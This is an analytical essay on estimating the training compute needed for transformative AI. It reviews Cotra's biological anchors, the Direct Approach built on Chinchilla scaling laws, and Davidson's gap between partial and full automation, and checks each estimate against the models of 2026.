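A model learning to predict text gets immediate feedback, because the next word shows whether its guess was right. Someone who runs a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was good. If an AI system could learn to run a company only from outcomes, every training example would have to include years of simulated experience.

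A small share of examples that are slow to score can account for most of the training compute. Suppose 1% of the examples take a year to score and the rest take one second. The average is then about 320,000 seconds, or nearly four days, so training takes about 320,000 times as much compute as it would if every example took one second.

Cotra also tried a version with ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times as long as the one before. A fixed share of the examples goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of what is left goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20%. Nobody knew which share was realistic or whether the examples would divide up this way.

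Cotra expected long horizons mainly because a replacement worker has to learn on the job. People pick up new skills from far fewer examples than standard training methods need, so she guessed that developers would have to train the ability to learn quickly. Evolution produced that ability in animals, and testing each change took about a generation.

But a person can often judge an action long before its results arrive, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers can use such judgments in training, or have models imitate experts. They can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and combine them into a long decision. Cotra pointed out that OpenAI's bot played the video game Dota at a strong level with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about 20 minutes. The bot was better at fast combat than at whole-game strategy, which suggests that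 short horizons work but leave some weakness in long-range planning.

### Does the comparison constrain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected using biology to estimate how much compute AI needs in his 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines". Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky argued that brains and gradient descent use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. As an analogy, he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

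In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had already used an estimate of the brain's computation to forecast, wrongly, human-level machines for around 2010. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thought Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring training. Yudkowsky reluctantly allowed that the right biological figure for training lies somewhere between a human childhood and evolution, which in Cotra's numbers is 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP, a range of 17 orders of magnitude. He also expected researchers to invent methods that work more like a child's learning and less like evolution's search, well before anyone could afford the compute that 2020 methods required.

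In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky accepted most of the specific weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful, because he read the anchors as limits. Evolution produced human brains through a crude search. If researchers can search at least as efficiently, they should need no more compute than evolution did. Cotra's probabilities fit this reading. She thought there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor's compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's would be.

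Yudkowsky replied that a ceiling doesn't justify putting the median at 2050. If new methods will probably arrive first, a forecast centred on the ceiling is too late. If people's ignorance of how to build AI wastes more compute than evolution's inefficiency did, the figure isn't a ceiling.

The anchors are easier to defend as an upper bound than as a point estimate, but a ceiling of 1e38 or 1e41 FLOP leaves a very wide range of possible requirements below it. Cotra's 90% also applies only if researchers have the data and simulated environments that training would need, and her total for evolution includes the animals' nervous systems but not the world they lived in.

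*Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* defends the low end of the range. It assumes that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network's, so scaling laws for one need not apply to the other. If so, a lifetime's worth of compute might be enough for researchers who worked out how the brain learns. Cotra's argument from what companies had failed to build would also be weaker, because they may have had enough compute without knowing how to use it.

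### How the forecast has changed

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, giving a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median around 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and put more weight on training with short horizons, and the field had moved faster than she expected.

A comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave another reason to doubt the brain-sized anchors. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study had shown that a model's performance depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. An animal can roughly double its data only by living twice as long, which is a severe disadvantage, so evolution may have favoured big brains that learn from little experience. Developers can add data more easily, and might reach the same ability with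 a much smaller model.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander guessed that Cotra's timelines had probably become shorter again. He attributed most of the error in her original forecast to its assumption that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data, it had grown 10.7-fold a year. The largest mistake was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra had expected to improve by about 30% a year but which had roughly tripled each year. She had based that estimate mainly on one study of image classifiers and had said this was the part of the model she had researched least.

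Going from about 1e23 FLOP in 2020 to 3e34 is an increase of 11.5 orders of magnitude, which takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later than 2041 partly because she expected spending growth and price improvements to level off eventually. The analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later model, an updated version of Cotra's, and got 2030.

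That matches what many forecasters now expect, but the agreement is weak support for the anchors, because correcting the speed doesn't test the estimate of required compute. Alexander couldn't tell whether Cotra's central estimate reflected a sound method or good luck. He was also divided on Yudkowsky's objection. No new paradigm has overturned the scaling of neural networks, but Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than 2050. Yudkowsky has since renewed his criticism in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, arguing that bad timelines steered Open Philanthropy's funding.

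Some newer forecasts do not use the brain as a reference. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the compute needed for an automated programmer from the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete.

### The anchors against the models of 2026

By 2022, Google's PaLM had passed the unadjusted lifetime figure, with about 2.5e24 FLOP. Training runs of 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP now use 100 to 1,000 times the lifetime figure, and the models still can't do all white-collar work. This refutes the simplest version of the lifetime anchor, in which AI training is about as efficient as human learning, but 1e24 FLOP could still be enough with some other method. If Carlsmith's estimate is right, people become competent on about that much, with help from whatever evolution built in. These training results don't contradict his estimate, because it concerns the speed needed to run a mind once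 the right software exists.

Cotra's adjusted figure of 1e28 is harder to test, because it assumes 2020 algorithms and so has to be compared with effective compute. If efficiency tripled every year for six years, the gain is 3^6, or about 730, and current runs are worth 7e28 to 7e29 FLOP in 2020 terms. The distance to each anchor is then:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Distance left, in orders of magnitude |
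|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 1e28 | −1.9 to −0.9 |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3.6 to 4.6 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 4.6 to 5.6 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 8.1 to 9.1 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 11.1 to 12.1 |

These distances depend heavily on the efficiency gain. If efficiency had only doubled each year, every distance would be about one order of magnitude greater, and current models would be close to the adjusted lifetime figure instead of clearly past it.

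Even a clearly negative distance would not rule out the lifetime anchor, because 1e28 was its median and about half of its probability lay above that. A forecaster could repeat Cotra's procedure and discard requirements that current models have already exceeded. If this removed two-thirds of the lifetime anchor's 5% probability and a quarter of the short-horizon anchor's 20%, the medium-horizon anchor's share would rise from 30% to about 33%, and the overall forecast would barely change.

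Current models' size is a more serious problem for the brain-sized anchors. If Claude Opus 4 models use 450 billion parameters per token, as Nesov guesses, they perform about 9e11 FLOP per token. At a human reading speed of roughly five tokens a second, that is about 4.5e12 FLOP per subjective second, less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain and about 1/2,000 of what Cotra assumed a transformative model would need. Cotra estimates that a mouse's brain runs at about 1e12 FLOP/s. Yet Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching experts on the professional tasks in GDPval.

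So a model can match experts on many well-specified office tasks despite being far smaller than a brain. The abilities that current models lack might still require larger ones. Reading speed also understates how much computing models do, since a model that reasons at length may generate thousands of tokens before it answers. But the comparison suggests that Cotra's central estimate for F was too high for a large part of white-collar work. Lowering F and P together would reduce the compute requirement by several orders of magnitude.

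The evidence on horizons also supports the lower-compute anchors, though less strongly. Developers still train models largely by next-token prediction, where feedback is immediate, and Astral Codex Ten noted in February that AI could already do tasks that take people hours. Some of what models learn from immediate feedback evidently carries over to longer tasks, as Cotra thought it might.

Alexander concluded from the same evidence that the seconds-long horizon was ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks of that length and AGI hasn't arrived. This seems to confuse the length of task a model can do with the amount of experience behind each training example. The short-horizon anchor's median is 1e31 FLOP, one or two orders of magnitude above current effective compute. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, developers will reach that median in one to two years, and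 the short-horizon anchor can then be tested the way the lifetime anchor can be now.

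## Can scaling laws for text prediction set an upper bound?

Most of the numbers in Cotra's anchors come from biology. She had also considered extrapolating from the performance of AI systems, but it wasn't clear which measure to use. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, chose pretraining loss. They work out how low the loss must be before a model's writing is indistinguishable from an expert's, then use a scaling law to find the compute needed to reach that loss. Epoch AI calls this method the Direct Approach.

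The method assumes that a model is competent if its work can't be distinguished from an expert's. If the model's work had faults that the expert's lacked, a good enough judge could use them to tell the two apart. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a chess model that a grandmaster can recognise as a model only after 250 moves on average. Most games end well before that, so the model must play about as well as a grandmaster. A model can also be competent without being indistinguishable from an expert. For example, a program can play Go brilliantly in a style that no person would mistake for human.

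They applied the idea to scientific papers, reasoning that AI able to automate science would probably be transformative. The same argument applies to any office work that ends in a document, such as a contract or an audit report.

### The ideal judge

An ideal judge knows how likely an expert and the model each are to write any given next token. The judge starts with even odds on who the author is and reads one token at a time. If an expert would write the next token with probability 0.2 and the model with probability 0.1, the odds in favour of the expert double. The judge stops once the odds reach a chosen level, such as 9 to 1, which corresponds to 90% confidence.

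Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each token adds or subtracts some evidence. The judge needs ln 9, or about 2.2 units, to reach 9 to 1. Pretraining loss uses the same units. If p is the true probability of a token and q is the model's, then, averaged over human text,

loss = average of −ln q

floor = average of −ln p

reducible loss = loss − floor = average of ln(p/q)

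The last expression is also the average evidence the ideal judge gains per token of human text. The judge needs about 22 tokens at a reducible loss of 0.1, and about 220 at 0.01.

Human judges miss most of this evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that they need some constant multiple of the ideal judge's tokens, called the slowdown. The formula is then

tokens needed to tell them apart = (log-odds required ÷ reducible loss) × slowdown

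### From loss to compute

The scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind study behind the Chinchilla model. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, they found

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

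The 1.69 is the floor. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it sees more text. Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D, so for any budget there is a best way to divide compute between a larger model and more text. With the best division, the formula reduces to

reducible loss ≈ 814 × (C/6)^(−0.154)

The exponent is (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

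Suppose that a model must pass as an expert for the length of a long paper, 15,000 tokens, before a judge with a slowdown of 50 reaches 9-to-1 odds. The calculation is:

1. The reducible loss can be at most 2.197 × 50 / 15,000, or about 0.0073.
2. Dividing 814 by 0.0073 gives about 111,000.
3. Raising 111,000 to the power 1/0.1535, or about 6.51, gives about 7e32.
4. Multiplying by six gives about 4e33 FLOP.

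The model would have about 9e14 parameters and train on about 8e17 tokens. Putting those numbers back into the law gives 0.0033 for model size and 0.0040 for data, which add up to 0.0073 as required. The training data would be nearly 30,000 times what Nesov guesses the Claude Opus 4 models trained on. Eight billion people each speaking 20,000 tokens a day would take about 13 years to produce that much text.

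Barnett and Besiroglu's full formula also allows for judges who reach the wrong verdict. At 9-to-1 odds, this cuts the average number of tokens by a fifth, so the model has to be slightly better and the compute requirement rises to about 2e34.

### How much the answer depends on the judge

With a slowdown of 10 instead of 50, the judge notices the model's faults in a fifth as many tokens. The reducible loss must then be a fifth as large, which raises the compute by a factor of 5^6.51, or about 4.5 orders of magnitude, to 2e38 FLOP. Making the text five times longer has the same effect, because length and slowdown affect the compute only through their ratio.

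| Length of text | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 50 | Slowdown of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 1e35 | 3e30 | 1e26 |
| 15,000 tokens | 2e38 | 4e33 | 1e29 |
| 100,000 tokens | 4e43 | 1e39 | 3e34 |

Nobody had good data on the slowdown, so Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from Epoch AI's staff. The resulting 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 289 for the slowdown, and about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens for the length. The implied medians are a slowdown of about 53 and a length of about 21,000 tokens, which give roughly 3e34 FLOP. The distribution is very wide, with about two-thirds of the probability between 3e27 and 2e41 FLOP. Some of the probability fell below about 1e25 FLOP, which the largest training runs had already used, so Barnett and Besiroglu shifted probability away from values near and below that level.

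Barnett's own estimate, with 2022 algorithms, was narrower. He gave a central range of 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP and thought 1e40 was a reasonable hard upper limit. He suggested estimating the slowdown from what Chinchilla could already write. For example, someone who thought it could write a convincing tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown between 10 and 50. He later centred his estimate on 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms.

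Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to say, quickly and accurately, when they were 90% sure who or what had written it. They also suggested testing the whole method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where researchers know how much compute AI needed to master each game.

A large slowdown lowers the compute requirement only by making the test easier, which weakens the argument that passing it proves competence. A judge who misses nearly all the evidence may also miss mistakes that would matter to an employer, such as GPT-5.5's fake picture of a building.

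### How far the fitted law can be trusted

The largest fixed budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments was 3e21 FLOP, so the worked example extends their law by a factor of more than a trillion. Over that range, a small error in the exponent becomes a very large error in the compute estimate.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed how large they can be. They recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the same formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded its constants. The new fit is

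loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

A better fit to the same experiments raises the exponent on compute from 0.154 to 0.178 and lowers the estimate in the worked example by 2.4 orders of magnitude, from 4e33 to about 2e31 FLOP. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, put the new constants into a version of Epoch AI's forecasting model and found that it predicted transformative AI sooner.

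Even a careful fit leaves extrapolations very uncertain. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) looked for alternative curves that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute in the data, the alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. The Direct Approach extrapolates billions of times further than that.

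The form of the law may also be wrong. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that Chinchilla's formula described its own data well when they fitted it to all the runs. When they fitted it only to the smaller runs, it poorly predicted runs that used fifty times more compute, and its predictions got worse as the gap widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed some curvature in their results that the formula leaves out.

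The scaling law's advice on how many training tokens to use per parameter is more robust than the Direct Approach, because it depends on how the law's two exponents compare with each other, while the Direct Approach depends on how large they are. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best number of tokens per parameter stays nearly constant because the exponents are almost equal.

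The loss floor is a more basic problem. It was 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the new one, a difference about 17 times the 0.0073 that the worked example allows. The method also assumes that the fitted floor is the true unpredictability of human text, but it may only be the lowest loss this kind of model can reach. If the true floor were 0.0073 lower, the ideal judge would gain at least that much evidence per token however large the model was, and no finite amount of compute would be enough. The floor also depends on the kind of text. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 on OpenAI's code is far below Chinchilla's floor, so such figures can't be used directly in the formula.

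### Does matching the text mean doing the job?

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere called the approach elegant but disliked some of its assumptions. He doubted that people behave like slow versions of an ideal judge, since they could notice that they were updating too slowly and correct for it. He thought it more likely that they sometimes read evidence as pointing the wrong way. He also noted that a model might be nearly perfect most of the time but occasionally make an obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures.

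Such mistakes are a serious difficulty, because a low pretraining loss does not by itself guarantee convincing output. The loss measures how well a model predicts human text, not how human its own text looks. A model could match an expert exactly, except for a 0.7% chance at each token of writing something no expert would ever write. Its reducible loss would be only about 0.007, low enough for the worked example. Yet it would make an obvious error about every 140 tokens, and a judge would catch it on the first page. Real models may not fail this way, and developers can remove many unlikely tokens when a model generates text.

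A finished document also leaves out much of the work behind it. A scientific paper reports the experiments that succeeded and usually omits the failed attempts and conversations that led to them. A model could write a worthless paper with invented measurements that no reader could tell from real ones. Barnett and Besiroglu let their judge use any tools and take unlimited time, which would expose some fabrications, but training on text doesn't give a model a laboratory or a client to question.

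Office work also often runs longer than one document. If the test were a million tokens of connected work on a legal case, with a slowdown of 50, the formula would put the requirement at about 3e45 FLOP, far more than Cotra's evolution anchor. This estimate may be much too high, because people divide long projects into shorter parts and check each one. But the length of a scientific paper is a convenient choice, and nothing shows it is right for every job.

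There are other reasons to think the requirement is too high, even for a single paper. To predict text, a model has to learn which examples a writer will choose, which misspellings are common and many other things that have little to do with doing the work well. A model can also become competent without imitating anyone. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games from the rules alone, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out that it became superhuman without human data.

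*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes both the rules of the game and AlphaZero's learning algorithm as simple, so nearly all of the system's skill came from computation. Most office tasks have no equivalent of winning or losing a game, but where developers can score the results, they can train a model directly to do good work instead of training it to imitate an expert.

The method gives only an upper bound on the distance, because indistinguishable work is sufficient for competence but not necessary, and competence may take less compute. Sempere described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. The conditions are that the scaling law holds, the fitted floor is the true one, and the text contains what matters about the job. These are demanding, and if any of them fails, the real requirement could be higher than the estimate.

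There is also little direct evidence linking such low losses to ability. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that predicting loss from compute and then benchmark scores from loss tends to compound errors. They got better extrapolations by predicting scores directly from compute. Barnett and Besiroglu use the theory of the ideal judge to get from loss to ability, which avoids fitting a second curve, but this step is untested.

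### From a compute requirement to a date

Epoch AI built a forecasting model that combines the Direct Approach with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. Because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, Epoch AI moved the distribution of compute requirements closer to 1e25 FLOP, multiplying each requirement's distance from that point by 5/7 on a logarithmic scale. A requirement of 1e32 FLOP, for example, became 1e30. Epoch AI chose the fraction by judging how loose the bound is.

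Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested how much the dates depend on the other inputs. They used predictions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts debated long-term risks in 2022. The tournament had no question about the compute requirement, so they left that part of the model unchanged.

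| Result for transformative AI | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending made the most difference, followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch AI expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. The tournament's figures now look much too low. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and if spending had grown by 20% a year, each dollar would have had to buy about four times as much computation every year. A later version of Epoch AI's model, with revised inputs, had a median of 2029.

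The forecasters probably wouldn't have accepted the model anyway. When the organisers asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, the superforecasters gave it a 3.75% chance and the experts 16%, far below the 53% and 65% in the table. Part of the difference may come from the definition, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year.

### The distance from the models of 2026

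The requirements assume 2022 algorithms. If efficiency has tripled every year since then, the gain over four years is 3^4, or 81, and current training runs of 1e26 to 1e27 FLOP are worth about 8e27 to 8e28. The distances are then:

| Estimate | Requirement (FLOP, 2022 algorithms) | Distance left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Barnett's central range | 1e30 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Worked example, with the 2024 refit | 2e31 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
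| Worked example, with the original constants | 4e33 | 4.7 to 5.7 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu's median inputs | 3e34 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
| High end of Barnett's central range | 1e35 | 6.1 to 7.1 |
| Worked example, with a slowdown of 10 | 2e38 | 9.3 to 10.3 |

Current models already exceed the smallest requirement in the earlier table, which is 1e26 FLOP for a 5,000-token text and a slowdown of 250. Since they still can't replace an expert, either the judge assumed in that estimate is too lenient or 5,000 tokens is too short a test.

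At current effective compute, the original law predicts a reducible loss of about 0.04 to 0.055. A judge with a slowdown of 50 should recognise a model's writing after roughly 2,000 to 2,800 tokens, or three to four pages. Yet the best models already match or beat experts in most GDPval comparisons. Training after pretraining can make a model more useful while giving it a recognisable style, so it can do good work without sounding human. The GDPval results suggest that the compute actually needed for self-contained tasks is well below the bound. They are weaker evidence about whole jobs, where the same models still fall short.

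## How much compute separates partial from full automation?

Cotra's anchors and the Direct Approach both estimate the compute needed for a single distant milestone. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added a nearer one. He asked how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that can do only 20% of them:

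effective FLOP gap = effective compute needed for 100% ÷ effective compute needed for 20%

His best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight orders plausible.

If people could tell when AI reached 20% automation, the gap would show how much more compute full automation needed, regardless of how much computation a brain performs. But Davidson, who did this work for Open Philanthropy, still relied on biology to estimate the requirement for full automation. He took Cotra's median for transformative AI as about 1e35 FLOP and multiplied it by 10 because doing every cognitive task is harder. This gave him a default requirement of 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

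### What counts as 20%

Davidson weights each task by the share of all 2020 earnings that people received for doing it. If people earned $1 of every $1,000 by proofreading, proofreading counts for 0.1%.

AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to software and workflows, and could finish them within a year if they prioritised them. Suppose an AI system could write a good presentation, but only from a plan in a special format. If preparing the plan cost more than the system saved, AI couldn't readily perform this task.

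World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to workers, so AI that took over 20% of the work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson calls the 20% figure fairly arbitrary. AI might take over 5% of the work through one or two successes, such as driverless cars, and by 50% it might already be transforming the economy. He also distinguishes performing tasks from automating them, since automating them requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does them.

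Nobody can measure these percentages precisely. In *Takeoff speeds report*, the full account of the framework, Davidson accepts that any attempt would involve many arbitrary judgments. He suggests that a sceptic treat the percentage as just a scale on which AI improves.

### Evidence for a wide or a narrow gap

Some of Davidson's evidence only sets an upper limit on the gap. The largest training run in 2022 used about 3e24 FLOP, so if full automation takes 1e36, the gap is at most about 11.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson also doubted that a model with 300 times as much compute, about 1e27 FLOP, could readily do a fifth of cognitive work, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

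The main reason to expect a wide gap is that some tasks are far easier for AI than others. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how OpenAI's GPT models would improve on a set of language benchmarks. In that extrapolation, the models pass 90% on the easiest benchmark with about four or five orders of magnitude less compute than on the hardest. Davidson reached an estimate of five orders of magnitude by starting from four, subtracting one because newer training methods gain more from each increase in compute, and adding two because paid work is more varied than language tests.

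Differences in training method could widen the gap further. AlphaStar and the language model GPT-1 were about the same size, but AlphaStar took about 2e23 FLOP to train and GPT-1 only 1e19. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's, they may take four orders of magnitude more compute than jobs that a language model of the same size can learn. Lengthening the horizon from ten seconds of experience per training example to a month also increases compute, by about five orders of magnitude.

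Davidson also considered how quickly AI improves within one domain. GPT-3 had about 2.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-2. He guessed that two more improvements of that size, or about four orders of magnitude after allowing for better training methods, would take a model from performing a fifth of language-based tasks to performing all of them. In the board game Go, about 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's AlphaGo, so crossing that range takes four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude.

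Comparisons between brains suggest a narrower gap. In studies of people, a brain 10% larger goes with roughly 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 24 such steps, which would add about 110 points. Davidson thought that going from an IQ of 45 to one of 155 would probably cross the gap. Training compute rises with roughly the square of model size, so a tenfold larger model takes about 100 times the compute, which would put the gap at two orders of magnitude. Davidson calls a similar extrapolation heroic. This estimate also treats intelligence as a single quantity, although calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers that few people could multiply in their heads.

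The gap may also be narrow because it is hard to automate only part of a job. The report's example has 100 basic tasks, and every job uses 90 of them. If employers can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of those 90, AI would have almost no effect for a long time and then take over most jobs at nearly the same point.

| Evidence | Suggested gap, in orders of magnitude | Davidson's weight (1 to 5) |
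|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Differences between domains | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Narrower than otherwise | 4 |
| What AI could do in 2022 | Tightens the upper limit | 3 |
| Progress within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | About 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
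| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 |

Davidson's best guess for the compute gap between partial and full automation depends on how much compute full automation requires. He expects a gap of two to three orders of magnitude if full automation takes only 1e30 FLOP, and five to six if it takes 1e38 or more.

A reviewer argued in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that Davidson shouldn't have averaged these figures, because several are lower bounds. Brain comparisons, for example, leave out the differences between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. If one method shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least five, the gap is at least five. The reviewer also doubted that progress within one domain was relevant at all. Only the very best Go players make a living from the game, so most of the range from amateur to champion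 has no economic value.

The point about averaging is right in principle, but each bound is a rough guess, and the largest of several guesses is likely to err upwards. The difficulty of automating part of a job also lowers the estimate. Five orders of magnitude seems about as defensible as four, and the evidence doesn't rule out either end of Davidson's range.

### The steps between 20% and 100%

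Davidson built the gap into a simulation of the economy called the Full Takeoff Model. It needs a compute threshold for every level of automation, and it calculates all of them from the requirement and the gap:

threshold = requirement ÷ gap^(k/7)

Here k is 0 for 100% of tasks, 4 for 50%, 7 for 20%, 8.5 for 10%, 9.5 for 5% and 10.5 for the point where automation begins. The model draws straight lines between these points on a logarithmic scale. With the default values, the thresholds are:

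| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective compute (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1e36 |
| 50% | 5e33 |
| 20% | 1e32 |
| 10% | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | 3.7e30 |
| Automation begins | 1e30 |

Automating 50% of the work takes about 50 times as much compute as automating 20%, and automating all of it takes 190 times as much as automating 50%. Each tenfold increase in compute generally automates more tasks than the one before. Davidson thought this pattern very likely because the increases up to 2022 had automated so few tasks.

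According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson would have guessed that going from 1% to 20% automation takes at least as much additional compute, measured in orders of magnitude, as going from 20% to 100%. The model uses half as much, partly to avoid a conflict with the evidence. If the two gaps were equal, a requirement of 1e30 FLOP for full automation and a gap of four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% would put 1% automation at about 1e22 FLOP. Training runs had passed that level long before, yet AI's revenues were far below the $500 billion a year that 1% of the work would be worth.

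### How partial automation speeds up the rest

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Their growth rates add together. Davidson first estimated that, without any help from AI, the total would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

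The Full Takeoff Model adds the effects of AI's own work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives equations for hardware research, software research, and the production of goods and services. At each step, the model calculates how many tasks the latest AI can do and assigns those tasks to AI. Output and research rise, and the proceeds pay for a larger training run, which starts the next step.

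Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it. If AI keeps pace on its own half, output doubles. If AI can do far more than that, output rises further, until the shortage of human work limits it. When AI does a share x of the tasks, Davidson's best guess puts the multiple of output between

1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3

Automating 20% of tasks multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters by 4 to 64. The lower figure in each range is the limit from Amdahl's law. The same reasoning applies to research, although a shortage of equipment, or of computing power for experiments in software research, can slow progress.

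Davidson models the effect on each part of the formula:

- Investment. When AI can do about 6% of tasks, companies and governments "wake up" to its value. The share of the world's chips in the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on chips doubles about every three years.
- Hardware. Each doubling of all the money ever spent on hardware research gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar.
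- Software. Each doubling of cumulative spending on software research gives about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

Crossing the gap takes about 12 years if human investment is modeled more carefully and AI's contribution is left out. Including AI's contribution shortens this to about five years but doesn't change the size of the gap. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median time from 20% to 100% automation was about three years, and the median year for full automation was 2043. The time was shorter partly because he discarded inputs under which AI could already have automated more of the economy than it had, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

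### Where the models of 2026 fall

Davidson's requirement for full automation is 1e36 FLOP, so the 20% threshold, four orders of magnitude lower, is 1e32 FLOP. Current training runs, at about 7e28 to 7e29 FLOP in 2020 terms, are 2.1 to 3.1 orders of magnitude short of the 20% threshold and 6.1 to 7.1 short of full automation.

They are also below 1e30, where automation begins in the model. Davidson's default inputs therefore imply that the AI of 2026 can't readily perform any meaningful share of cognitive work. That is hard to accept, given how models perform on GDPval and similar tests. We can't determine from those tests whether the true share is 3% or 20%, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

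Either the requirement of 1e36 FLOP for full automation is too high, or the gap of four orders of magnitude between partial and full automation is too narrow. How much more compute is needed depends on which is wrong. The table assumes that current models have about 2e29 FLOP of effective compute, the middle value, and uses three hypothetical values for the share of tasks they can do. It then corrects either the requirement or the gap and holds the other fixed.

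| Share AI can do now | Requirement, if the gap is 4 orders | Distance left, in orders | Gap, if the requirement is 1e36 | Distance left, in orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6e34 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 2e34 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 2e33 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

If AI can do more than Davidson expected, we could lower his estimate of the compute needed for full automation, which would bring it closer. Or we could keep that estimate and widen the gap between partial and full automation. Early automation would then have been easier than he thought, but the hardest tasks would be as far away as before. We can't determine from current abilities alone which correction is right, because they are evidence only about the easier tasks.

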